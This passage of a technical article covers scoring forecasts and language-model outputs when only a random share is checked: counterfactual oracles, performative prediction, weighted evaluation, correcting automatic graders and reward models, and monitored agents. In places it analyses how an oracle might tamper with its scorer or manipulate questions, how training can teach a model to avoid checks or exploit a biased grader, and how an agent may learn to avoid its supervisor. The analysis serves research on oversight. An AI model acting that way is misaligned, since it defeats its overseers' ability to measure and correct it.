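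The discussion also covered a problem with giving a score of zero to answers that people read. If the training method treats that zero as feedback, then at a 1% erasure rate, an answer that is worse by 0.01 when scored is worse by only 0.0001 on average, and the learner may never detect the difference. The participants' solution was to skip the learning step after every answer that people read. They also suggested training the oracle on existing data first, so that it needs erasures only to keep up with changes in the world.

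### Objections to the scheme

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the proposal in machine-learning terms. After the system has answered, a small random share of the questions become training examples. People or instruments then establish the correct answers without seeing the system's. Paul Christiano had described nearly the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on Arbital. If the system can't predict the draw, the questions it trains on can't differ systematically from the ones people use it for. This protects against outdated training data, but not against readers' reactions to the answers.

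In the comments on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable system might tamper with. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the machine only stored the answer and measured its distance from an independently obtained one. Christiano added that the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't optimise for tampering. But Dai then noticed that a system that minimises its real error behaves identically to one that minimises the recorded error until there is a chance to tamper, so nobody can tell from the scores which one the training has produced. Dai edited the post to say that this changed its original claim that such tampering "can't happen".

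The scheme also assumes that the oracle is indifferent to its scores on later questions. An oracle that cared about them might use the answers people read to make future questions easier. Dai argued that training on one question at a time should remove this tendency. Evan Hubinger thought it could survive, because systems with longer-term aims might be simpler and so easier for training to find. Neither had an experiment to settle the question. The post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they are blind to the consequences of their predictions, and that the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

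A stranger objection, from the comments on *Contest*, applies even to a perfectly honest oracle. Suppose people ask it to predict the message they would most want to send back from a week in the future. If a hostile AI took power during a week in which nobody read the answer, it could write that message itself. An accurate oracle would predict the hostile message, and people in the ordinary world would read it. By passing messages back a week at a time, the hostile AI could reach people decades before it existed. One reply was to stop using oracles for a week after any one-week forecast is erased, which would break the chain of messages. The objector called this a big improvement, though a hostile AI that arose within the week itself could still write the message. The worry is speculative, and it matters little when the answer is only a number.

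### Dividing by the probability of the action that followed

People can read a forecast, act on it and still score it if it states what will happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single forecast can be right, because one above 50% leads to few cases and any other leads to many. But a pair of forecasts, "many cases without distancing, few with it", is right whatever the officials do.

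Scoring such conditional forecasts can still reward lying. In the decision-market examples, the forecaster lied about an action that nobody took, but Boeken and colleagues constructed a case in which the scored forecast is itself false. An event has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The decision-maker takes B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. Honest forecasts therefore lead to A, while a forecaster who reports 40% for both gets B. The outcome under B is so much easier to predict that the false forecast for B has a lower expected loss than the honest forecast for A.

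The table also covers a decision-maker who ignores the forecasts one time in three and tosses a coin.

| How the decision-maker acts and scores | Expected loss, honest (50% and 25%) | Expected loss, false (40% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| No coin toss, with or without weights | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Coin toss one time in three, no weights | 0.240 | 0.218 |
| Coin toss one time in three, with weights | 0.438 | 0.470 |

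In the first row, the decision-maker's action always has a probability of 1, so dividing the loss by that probability changes nothing. The coin toss makes honesty the better choice only if the decision-maker also divides the loss by the probability that the action taken had given the forecasts, as in a decision market. That probability is 5/6 for the action the forecasts point to and 1/6 for the other.

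In October 2025, Boeken and colleagues proved that this weighting makes any proper score proper again under two conditions. Every action must have a positive probability whatever the forecast, and the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. The second condition fails for the bank. If the two actions are guaranteeing deposits and not guaranteeing them, depositors may still react directly to the forecast under either policy, so a false alarm can still earn a good score. A forecast could also be conditional on what the depositors do, but then each of their possible reactions would need a known, positive probability, and nobody can randomise how depositors behave.

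Unless the decision-maker sets the probabilities, someone has to estimate them, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased way to do so exists. They propose another score that doesn't need the probabilities or the second condition. If n similar banks receive the same forecast r and a share s of them suffer runs, the forecaster's penalty is

(r − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability, so the average penalty is [r − f(r)]². In the bank example, forecasting a run with certainty now has an expected penalty of about 0.003, and an honest forecast of 10% has none. But a forecast of 90% has none either, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the safer fixed point. The score also requires at least two comparable, independent outcomes under the same forecast, which a one-off event can't provide.

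### Auditing the forecaster

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether the threat of an audit could keep forecasters honest. In the model, everyone sees the forecast, the scorer always scores it, and an auditor may also catch a misreport and impose a fine c. Let p be the event's chance before anyone reads the forecast. In one version, publishing a forecast r moves the chance part of the way towards r, to αr + (1 − α)p. The auditor catches a misreport with a probability that rises with the distance between r and p, such as (r − p)².

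Chan's main result is that no fine is large enough. Under any strictly proper rule, if p is strictly between 0 and 1 and isn't exactly 0.5, an honest report is not the best one. With the Brier loss, the best report is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α),

as long as the fine is large enough to make the bottom of the fraction positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose p is 0.7 and publication moves the chance halfway to the forecast. Without audits, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A fine of 1 brings the best report down to 0.8, a fine of 10 to 0.71, and a fine of 100 to 0.701. Exaggerating by a very small amount brings a gain proportional to the exaggeration, while the expected fine is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration always pays.

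Which way forecasters lie depends on how people react to the forecast. In Chan's second version, forecasters do best by being too cautious, because extreme forecasts push the chance of the event towards 50%. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win might not bother to vote.

The solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy, and to impose fines only through an audit. The honest report is then the best one because it has no chance of a fine. But the auditor must be able to tell how far a report is from p, which can't be determined from a single outcome, so Chan's auditor would need other evidence, such as internal documents obtained by subpoena. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one, and that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm.

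Even a successful audit may leave readers with the wrong probability. If the candidate has a 90% chance of winning before anyone sees a forecast, Chan's second version implies that publishing an honest forecast of 90% lowers the chance to about 64%.

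## Measuring a language model with few human labels

Checking a language model's answer doesn't change whether it is right. Evaluators can also set every check probability themselves, so unlike medical researchers, they don't have to estimate the weights from records. Their main problem is noise, which can get much worse when they divide by small probabilities.

### How much a weighted average varies

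Suppose there are N predictions, and prediction i would have a loss of s_i if someone checked it. The checkers pick it with probability π_i, independently of the others. As before, C_i is 1 if they pick it and 0 if they don't, and the weighted estimate of the average loss is

(1/N) × sum of C_i × s_i/π_i.

This is right on average. To find out how much it varies, treat the losses as fixed numbers, so that only the draw is random. C_i has a variance of π_i(1 − π_i). Multiplying C_i by s_i/π_i multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so prediction i contributes

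π_i(1 − π_i) × s_i²/π_i² = (1/π_i − 1)s_i².

The draws are independent, so these contributions add up. The sampling variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) × sum of (1/π_i − 1)s_i²,

and its square root is the standard error. A prediction with a check probability of 1 adds nothing. At 5%, its squared loss counts 19 times, and at 0.1% it counts 999 times.

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers and 500 checks, suppose the model assigns 100% confidence to every answer but is wrong on 1% of the 9,000 easy ones and 49% of the 1,000 hard ones. The Brier loss is then 1 for each of the 580 wrong answers and 0 for the rest, so the true average is 0.058. The root-mean-square loss, which is the square root of the average squared loss, is 0.1 for the easy answers and 0.7 for the hard ones.

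With uniform checks at 5%, the sum in the formula is 19 × 580 = 11,020. Its square root is about 105, and dividing by 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.0105. A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.02 on either side of the estimate, which is wide relative to the true average of 0.058. Drawing exactly 500 answers, instead of deciding on each one separately, would reduce the standard error only to about 0.0102.

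### Checking more where losses are larger

The checkers can lower the standard error to 0.0067 with the same 500 checks by making each answer's chance of being checked proportional to the root-mean-square loss for its group. Easy answers then have about a 3% chance and hard ones about 22%, which gives roughly 281 easy checks and 219 hard ones. Uniform checking would need about 1,130 checks to reach the same standard error.

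No other split is better, because moving a little check probability from one answer to another would not lower the variance further. Raising π_i slightly reduces that answer's contribution to the variance in proportion to s_i²/π_i². Under uniform checks, this reduction is on average 49 times as large for a hard answer as for an easy one, so moving checks to the hard answers lowers the variance. This stops helping when the loss divided by the check probability is the same for both kinds. In the example, that ratio is 0.1/0.03125 = 3.2 for easy answers and 0.7/0.21875 = 3.2 for hard ones.

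Checkers don't know an answer's loss before checking it, so they have to use the root-mean-square loss they expect from similar answers. Survey statisticians have long used a version of this rule, called Neyman allocation, for separate groups, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts it to testing language models.

#### When the guesses are wrong

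Suppose half of the hard answers look so easy that the checkers give each only a 0.1% chance of being checked. These 500 answers include 245 errors. There is a 78% chance that the checkers find none of these errors, which would leave the estimate near 0.034 instead of 0.058. If they do find any, each one counts 1,000 times and adds 0.1 to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average but almost never close to the truth. The evaluators may not notice, because a standard error calculated from the checked answers will look small whenever the sample misses these errors.

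In *Active Statistical Inference*, a paper on choosing which labels to collect, Zrnic and Candès (2024) guard against this by mixing the chosen probabilities with uniform ones. In a half-and-half mixture, every answer has at least half the chance of being checked that it would have under uniform checking. The standard error in the example is then at most about 1.4 times that of uniform checking, however bad the guesses are. The table shows the standard errors for 500 checks.

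| How the checkers spread the checks | Guesses right | Half the hard answers look very easy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| In proportion to the guessed loss | 0.0067 | 0.0498 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.0073 | 0.0112 |

The mixture avoids nearly all of the damage from wrong guesses while losing little of the benefit of right ones. The minimum probability also gives every prediction a nonzero chance of being scored, which is necessary for the incentive to report honestly.

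A language model's confidence can be a poor guide to which predictions need checking. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. The model was often overconfident, so some texts had a tiny chance of being labeled and a huge weight if they were, and the confidence intervals were often wide. Li and colleagues also used a small neural network to predict survey answers. When it had little training data, prioritizing the people it was unsure about worked worse than choosing people uniformly at random.

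To fix this, they estimate how wrong the uncertainty scores might be and move the probabilities towards uniform accordingly. In their experiments this was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or following the scores, though they warn that the method depends on a setting for how large the errors could be. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into check probabilities.

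### Correcting an automatic grader

Evaluators can also use an automatic grader, a model that estimates the judgement a human would give. It is cheap enough to run on all 10,000 answers. Let g_i be the grader's estimate of the loss on answer i. The corrected estimate takes that score for every answer and adds the weighted difference between human and grader on the checked ones:

(1/N) × sum of [g_i + C_i(s_i − g_i)/π_i].

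The expected value of the bracket is g_i + (s_i − g_i) = s_i. The grader's score cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if the grader prefers long answers or gives scores at random. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this general approach for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the machine, and they get narrower as the predictions improve. Zrnic and Candès extended the approach to unequal check probabilities.

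The correction also removes the incentive to word answers to suit the grader. If a model does this, its losses in the first term fall, but the correction adds the same amount back on average.

For the cancellation to work, the grader's scores must not depend on which answers people checked. Developers can accidentally break this condition if they adjust the grader's instructions until it agrees with the human labels and then use the same labels for the correction. The grader will then look more accurate on the checked answers than it is on the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares this to p-hacking and advises developers to tune the grader on separate labels.

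#### When a grader adds noise

The variance has the same form as before, with the grader's error in place of the loss:

(1/N²) × sum of (1/π_i − 1)(s_i − g_i)².

A perfect grader would remove the sampling noise, but a poor one can increase it. Suppose the grader in the example with 580 wrong answers marks each answer right or wrong. If it agrees with humans on 97% of answers, it makes 300 mistakes, and the standard error under uniform checks falls from 0.0105 to 0.0075. If it agrees on 90%, it makes 1,000 mistakes, and the standard error rises to 0.0138.

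An agreement rate of 90% is lower than the 94% a grader would get by calling every answer right. For right-or-wrong verdicts and a fixed number of checks, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar formula, in which the noise from the correction grows with the grader's error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a grader's bias differently but also finds that the result is more precise than human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough.

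Evaluators can fix this by giving the grader's scores less weight, replacing g_i with λg_i in both places. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and setting λ to zero ignores the grader. If the 90% grader's mistakes are equally common among right and wrong answers, the best λ is about 0.36, which gives a standard error of 0.0087. The grader made the estimate worse at full weight, but with this λ it reduces the number of checks needed by almost a third. Evaluators have to estimate the best λ from the labels, which is less reliable when there are few of them.

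When a grader scores the model's answers, human checks should go to the answers the grader is likely to misgrade. Obviously wrong answers need few human checks if the grader will mark them wrong.

### How many labels a grader saves

With uniform checks and a well-chosen λ, the saving depends mainly on ρ², the squared correlation between human and grader scores. Arawjo gives a formula for how many ordinary human labels n checked ones are worth:

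n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

Checking 500 of 10,000 answers is worth about 620 labels if ρ² is 0.2, 810 if it is 0.4, 1,160 if it is 0.6 and 2,080 if it is 0.8. In Arawjo's simulations, a grader with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth 1.57 labels on average. With a ρ² of 0.2, each could be worth as little as 1.06, and Arawjo recommends not using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2.

Running the grader on more answers helps only up to a point. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers an evaluator who wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a grader with a ρ² of 0.7. With 2,000 automatic ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Even with unlimited automatic ratings, the evaluator would need 60, because only human labels can measure the part of human judgement that the grader can't predict.

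*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the correction on six datasets of human ratings of machine translation. The study treated the full set of human scores as the truth, hid most of them, and repeatedly estimated the quality difference between two translation systems from 20 to 200 human-rated inputs. The share of human ratings saved was approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. Because the correlation is squared, its sign doesn't matter, so even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save ratings.

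These tests also showed that it is better, where possible, to have people rate both systems' translations of the same inputs. Using different inputs increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With small samples, the standard significance test could also produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a more reliable alternative, although it detects fewer real differences.

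It can be much harder to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer than whether an answer is correct. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that the correction helped only marginally on 5,360 comparisons where a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. The gains were larger when the paper used the model's preferences only for the kinds of comparison where they matched human ones.

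#### The cost of skipping the correction

Many evaluators check that an automatic grader agrees with people on a small sample, then rely only on its scores. In the translation experiments, 95% confidence intervals calculated from one language-model grader's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human ratings alone.

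High agreement with humans does little to prevent false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when the grader's agreement with humans was "almost perfect", probably because a grader with little random error but a steady bias produces a wrong result with a small margin of error. Right-or-wrong verdicts were safer, but at an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, the false-positive rate was still about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

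One of Arawjo's examples uses simulated data on a program that gives feedback after practice job interviews. A developer adds instructions to write more plainly, which improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. The grader is biased toward long answers, so it scores the shorter feedback 0.08 points lower on average. After the developer labels 15 randomly chosen items from each version by hand, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The grader's agreement with the human labels is 0.83, high enough that most people would trust it.

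#### Choosing the check rate by cost

Evaluators who can generate as many answers as they like have to decide how many to give to people and how many to the grader alone. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best rate for uniform checks. If a grader's rating costs a fraction k of a human one, v is the variance of the human ratings, and m is the grader's mean squared error, the best check rate is

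√[k × m/(v − m)].

If the grader costs 1% as much as a person and m is half of v, people should rate 10% of the answers. If m is a fifth of v, they should rate 5%. When m is nearly as large as v, the grader isn't worth its cost and people should rate every answer.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons between two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Their method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points in the win rate with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater in that experiment was another language model, not a person, and they had trained the cheap rater to imitate it. They also tested the method on human judgements of whether answers were correct and supported by their sources. It again improved the estimates, but choosing which answers to check was barely better than checking answers at random at a well-chosen uniform rate.

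### Is it worth choosing what to check?

Uneven checking more than halved the number of checks in the example with easy and hard answers, but the gains in real evaluations vary widely. When check rates are low, the best allocation needs about

(average root-mean-square error)² / (average squared error)

times as many checks as a uniform draw, where the error is the difference between human and grader, or just the loss if there is no grader. In the example, this is 0.16²/0.058, or 44%. If the errors are equally large everywhere, it is 100% and there is nothing to gain.

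Kim's calculations show that checking some kinds of answer more often than others can save few human ratings. Suppose an evaluator has 500 answers that the grader predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 that it predicts badly (ρ² = 0.3), and wants the precision of 200 human ratings. The best allocation takes 94 human ratings, and by Kim's formula a uniform draw would take about 101. A poor allocation that concentrates on the first kind takes 195. In the cases Kim examined, uneven checking saved at most about 13% of the human ratings, and only about 2% when the grader's accuracy differed moderately between the two kinds. An evaluator who isn't sure where the grader is weak may reasonably prefer a uniform draw.

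Zrnic and Candès found larger gains outside language-model evaluation. In a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, their method needed over 85% fewer responses than a plain sample to estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging with the same precision. It needed only about 25% fewer than a uniform sample that used the same machine predictions, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. In census data on age and income, the method saved over 60% compared with the uniform sample, so the choice of people mattered more there.

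Sampling saves the most labels when many earlier language models have been scored on the same benchmark. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) used the results of about 2,200 older models to predict which questions a new model would get right. After each answer, their method updates the predictions and draws the next question at random, favoring questions whose outcome is uncertain. It spreads a small share of the probability, 5% by default, evenly over all questions so that each has some chance of being drawn.

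On another 2,200 models, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match the method's precision. The strongest simpler methods, which also used the older models' results, needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many. When a benchmark had no history and the method used information from a different benchmark instead, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many. These tests used recorded right-or-wrong results, so they measured savings in questions, not in human labels, though the two are the same when an expert has to judge each answer.

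The probabilities can change as results come in, as long as evaluators set each one before seeing the result of that check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings where earlier human preferences influence which pair of models people compare next.

### Capping the weights

Another way to reduce noise is to cap the weights, also known as clipping, as the survival researchers did. In the example with easy and hard answers, the best allocation gives each checked easy answer a weight of 32. Capping it at 20 makes the easy answers count for too little, so the expected estimate falls from 0.058 to about 0.055. But the standard error also falls, from 0.0067 to 0.0053. Counting both bias and noise, the typical error is 0.0063, slightly lower than without the cap. However, an ordinary confidence interval would not account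 for the bias.

That can be a sensible tradeoff if the reports are already final and the evaluators only want to measure them. It is much riskier if the forecaster knows about the cap and can respond to it.

In the earlier example, the checkers look at every report below 0.5 and one in five of the rest. With the full weight of 5, a forecaster who believes 0.4 does best to report 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.24. If the scorer caps weights at 2, the expected loss from reporting 0.5 falls from 0.25 to 0.2 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the forecaster does better to report 0.5. The cap reduces the standard deviation of the score for a report of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.2, but it again gives forecasters a reason to misreport any belief between about 0.11 and 0.5.

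A milder cap doesn't help much. The weight would have to be at least 4.8 to keep this forecaster honest, and at least 4.95 for a forecaster with a belief of 0.45. Any cap below 5 rewards some forecasters with beliefs just under 0.5 for rounding up.

Adding a grader changes the effect of the cap. With a check probability of one in five and a weight of 2, the expected score is

g + 0.2 × 2 × (s − g) = 0.6g + 0.4s.

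The grader's rating now makes up 60% of the score, and the human checks correct only the other 40%. If the grader has a weakness, the model can raise its score by exploiting it, which matters most when developers train the model on the score.

Raising the lowest check probabilities limits the weights without creating these incentives, but it takes more human work. To keep every weight at 2 or less, the checkers would have to look at half of the reports of 0.5 or more, instead of one in five.

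## Training a model on sparse human evaluation

A person decides how to respond to a score, but in training an algorithm uses the score to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The effect of a scoring rule therefore depends on how these updates change the model's answers, and the model doesn't have to know the rule or want a good score.

### Updates from a random sample

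The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose people check each answer with probability c, by a draw that ignores both the answer and whether it is right. An unchecked answer contributes nothing, so the expected gradient is

c × ∇L + (1 − c) × 0 = c∇L.

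This gradient points in the same direction as the one from checking everything. It is shorter, but developers can make up for that by taking larger steps or by averaging over only the checked answers, so they don't need inverse-probability weights.

Checking only a sample of the answers adds noise. An average over 500 checked answers has 20 times the variance of an average over 10,000, so its random error is about 4.5 times as large. The unchecked answers have no effect, so the model could have answered only the 500 questions with the same result. Generating the other 9,500 answers is useful only if somebody wants them or if something cheaper than a person can grade them.

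Weights matter when the check rate depends on the topic, because the same parameters produce the answers on every topic. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are medical and right 70% of the time, and the other 9,000 are right 90% of the time. People check half of the medical answers and one in twenty of the others. A model flexible enough to treat the topics separately can learn to report 0.7 and 0.9 with or without weights. A model that can report only one number should report 0.88, but without weights it learns 0.79 because over half of the checked answers are medical. Weighting each checked medical answer by 2 and each of the others by 20 corrects this to 0.88, but makes the 950 checks only about as informative as 550 equally weighted ones.

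Large models fall between these extremes. They can distinguish medicine from other topics, but training stops long before they fit every topic perfectly. An update that improves a model's medical answers also changes its answers on other topics.

### When training learns to avoid checks

In an earlier example, the checkers looked at every report below 0.5 and one in five of the rest, so a forecaster who believed 0.4 did best by reporting 0.5. Whether training produces the same result depends on how developers calculate the update.

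If the model outputs its confidence r as a number, developers can differentiate the Brier loss directly. With a check probability of c(r), the expected gradient with respect to r is

c(r) × 2(r − p).

This is zero only at r = p, so training leads to an honest report. The calculation treats the set of checked answers as fixed, even though a different report would have made a check less likely.

Language models usually write their confidence as text, and developers train them by reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples several outputs and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If unchecked answers get a penalty of zero, the average penalty is 0.05 for reporting 0.5 and 0.24 for reporting 0.4. Training then moves the model towards reporting 0.5, even if the model has no information about how the checkers choose which answers to check.

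Leaving unchecked answers out of the update can solve this, depending on what the algorithm compares each answer with. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only checked answers, a report of 0.4 has a higher expected reward (−0.24) than a report of 0.5 (−0.25). But suppose the algorithm compares every answer with the average for a whole batch of easier questions, say −0.17. Both reports are now below average, and the algorithm discourages 0.4 more strongly because people check it five times as often, so the model again learns to report 0.5.

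GRPO also affects which answers developers should check. If each group has eight answers and people check a random 5% of individual answers, only about 6% of groups will have two or more checked answers to compare. It's better to draw 5% of the questions and check all eight answers to each.

A weight for a whole question must multiply the update after GRPO has divided by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward in the group by 20 before that step also multiplies the standard deviation by 20, so the weight cancels out.

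### How much a learner can do with few labels

*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives the classic theoretical result on learning from few outcomes. A forecaster faces n questions in sequence and can follow any of N experts, but can ask to see only about m outcomes. The forecaster aims to lose little more than the best expert in hindsight.

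The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, sets out the algorithm. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the forecaster does the following:

1. Pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to the experts' weights, and follow that expert's prediction.
2. Toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability ε = m/n.
3. On heads, buy the outcome and multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss/ε), where η sets the size of the update. On tails, leave the weights alone.

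Dividing the loss by ε is inverse-probability weighting, so each expert's estimated total loss is right on average. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is set to √(2m ln N)/n, the forecaster's expected total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most

n√(2 ln N / m).

Suppose the experts are ten language models and the forecaster buys 500 outcomes for 10,000 questions. The bound is then about 0.096 per question. Buying all 10,000 outcomes would reduce it to 0.021. Halving the bound takes four times as many outcomes, however many questions there are, so with 500 outcomes it is still 0.096 for a million questions. Going from ten experts to a thousand, with 500 outcomes, raises the bound only to 0.166.

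No algorithm can do much better in general. Even with just two experts, every algorithm has an expected excess of at least 0.14n/√m on some sequence of outcomes. When one expert is nearly perfect, the bound on the excess falls roughly in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing all the earlier predictions and coin tosses, as long as the opponent can't predict the next toss. If the forecaster checked every twentieth outcome on a fixed schedule, the opponent could make the checked questions unrepresentative of the rest.

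Because ε is the same for every question, dividing by it only changes the size of the step. In the example, the exponent is 0.096 times the loss, the same as if the forecaster had run the algorithm on 500 questions and obtained every outcome. This agrees with the result for gradients under uniform checks.

A forecaster can sometimes use fewer labels by requesting them when they are most useful. In simulations with 50,000 questions, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a forecaster using an adaptive rule requested far fewer labels and did only slightly worse than one that requested them all.

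These theorems are about choosing from a fixed list of experts. They don't guarantee anything about training a neural network, because it has far too many possible settings to list and training may never find the best one.

### Three ways to use the same human grades

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but should do well in all of them. Paul Christiano treated this as one part of a larger problem. Another part, which he called reward engineering, is to design an evaluation worth training on, even if it takes too many resources to run every time.

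Suppose developers can afford 500 human grades for 10,000 answers. They have at least three ways to use them.

#### Training only on checked answers

The developers draw 500 answers at random, people grade them, and the algorithm updates the model using only those grades. This rewards the model for matching the graders' judgement, so if they like flattery, it learns to flatter. However, there is no automatic grader to add further errors.

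Human grades can go out of date quickly. A reference answer to a maths problem can be used to grade any later attempt at it, but a grade for an essay applies only to that essay. Once training has changed the model, people have to grade its new essays. If training takes 100 updates, 500 grades come to only five per update.

#### Training on a reward model

A reward model is an automatic grader used for training. People grade the 500 answers, the developers train the reward model to predict those grades, and the reward model then grades everything the main model produces. This gives 10,000 rewards instead of 500, and as many more as the developers want in later rounds. But the main model is rewarded for answers that the reward model grades highly, and those grades match human grades only where the reward model's predictions are right.

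*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People chose the better of two short video clips, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a research programme based on the same separation between learning what people want and learning how to do it.

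A random sample of early answers stops being representative when training changes how the model answers. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all their comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. With fresh comparisons, the reward model can learn from the agent's new behaviour, but it can still be wrong about behaviour people haven't seen.

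#### Correcting the reward model with human checks

Developers can also give every answer the reward model's grade and add a weighted correction to the answers that people check, as evaluators do when they correct an automatic grader. With a check rate of 5%, the reward for a checked answer is g + 20(s − g), where g is the predicted grade and s is the human one. The predicted grade cancels on average, so an answer's expected reward is again its human grade, and the reward model affects only how noisy the reward is.

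Suppose the model can write in a plain or a padded style. People would approve 70% of the plain answers and 60% of the padded ones, but the reward model predicts approval rates of 70% for plain answers and 75% for padded ones.

| How developers calculate the reward | Average for plain | Average for padded | Style that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades on checked answers only | 0.70 | 0.60 | Plain |
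| Reward model on every answer | 0.70 | 0.75 | Padded |
| Reward model with the full correction | 0.70 | 0.60 | Plain |
| Reward model with correction weights capped at 2 | 0.70 | 0.735 | Padded |

The full correction produces some extreme rewards. If the reward model gives an answer 0.8 and a person fails it, the reward is 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Capping the weights would make these rewards less extreme, but in this example any cap below about 6.7 would again let the model raise its average reward by padding its answers.

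The standard GRPO calculation can have the same effect as a cap. Suppose eight answers in a group all have a predicted grade of 0.8, and people check one of them and fail it. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the failed answer a value of −2.65 whether the correction has a weight of 2 or 20. For the correction to work, developers have to leave out the division by the standard deviation or find another way to keep the weight.

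The correction also requires human grades of the model's current answers throughout training, because grades of older answers can't show whether the reward model misjudges a new style. Training directly on human grades has the same requirement, but if the reward model is accurate, using the correction gives a less noisy update from the same number of grades.

### When the agent affects whether it is watched

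In all three methods, the developers decide what to check. Since 2024, researchers have also studied agents whose own actions determine whether they see a reward. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent, has states, actions and a reward after each action. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor that can hide the reward from the agent.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The hidden rewards are therefore missing rather than zero. An agent that treats them as zero may learn to avoid the supervisor when the visible rewards are mostly penalties, for the same reason that a model can learn to report 0.5.

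Sometimes the agent incurs a penalty for having its rewards monitored. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one farther away, but it sees a coin's value only after pushing a button that turns on monitoring and carries a penalty. A common learning strategy is to assume that anything untried is as good as possible. Under that assumption the two coins look equally valuable, so the agent takes the nearer one and never finds out that the other is worth more. To learn the best behaviour, it first has to push the button, even though doing so looks like a mistake.

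Some of these problems have no solution. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the rewards are never observable. This violates positivity, so weights can't fix it.

### Mixing a few correct labels with many doubtful ones

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how much a small number of correct labels can help. They trained language models on maths problems but revealed the correct answers to only 20% of them. For other problems, they graded answers automatically by majority vote. The model answered each problem several times, and its most common answer counted as correct.

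The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems for three sizes of the Qwen3 model, measured in billions of parameters.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
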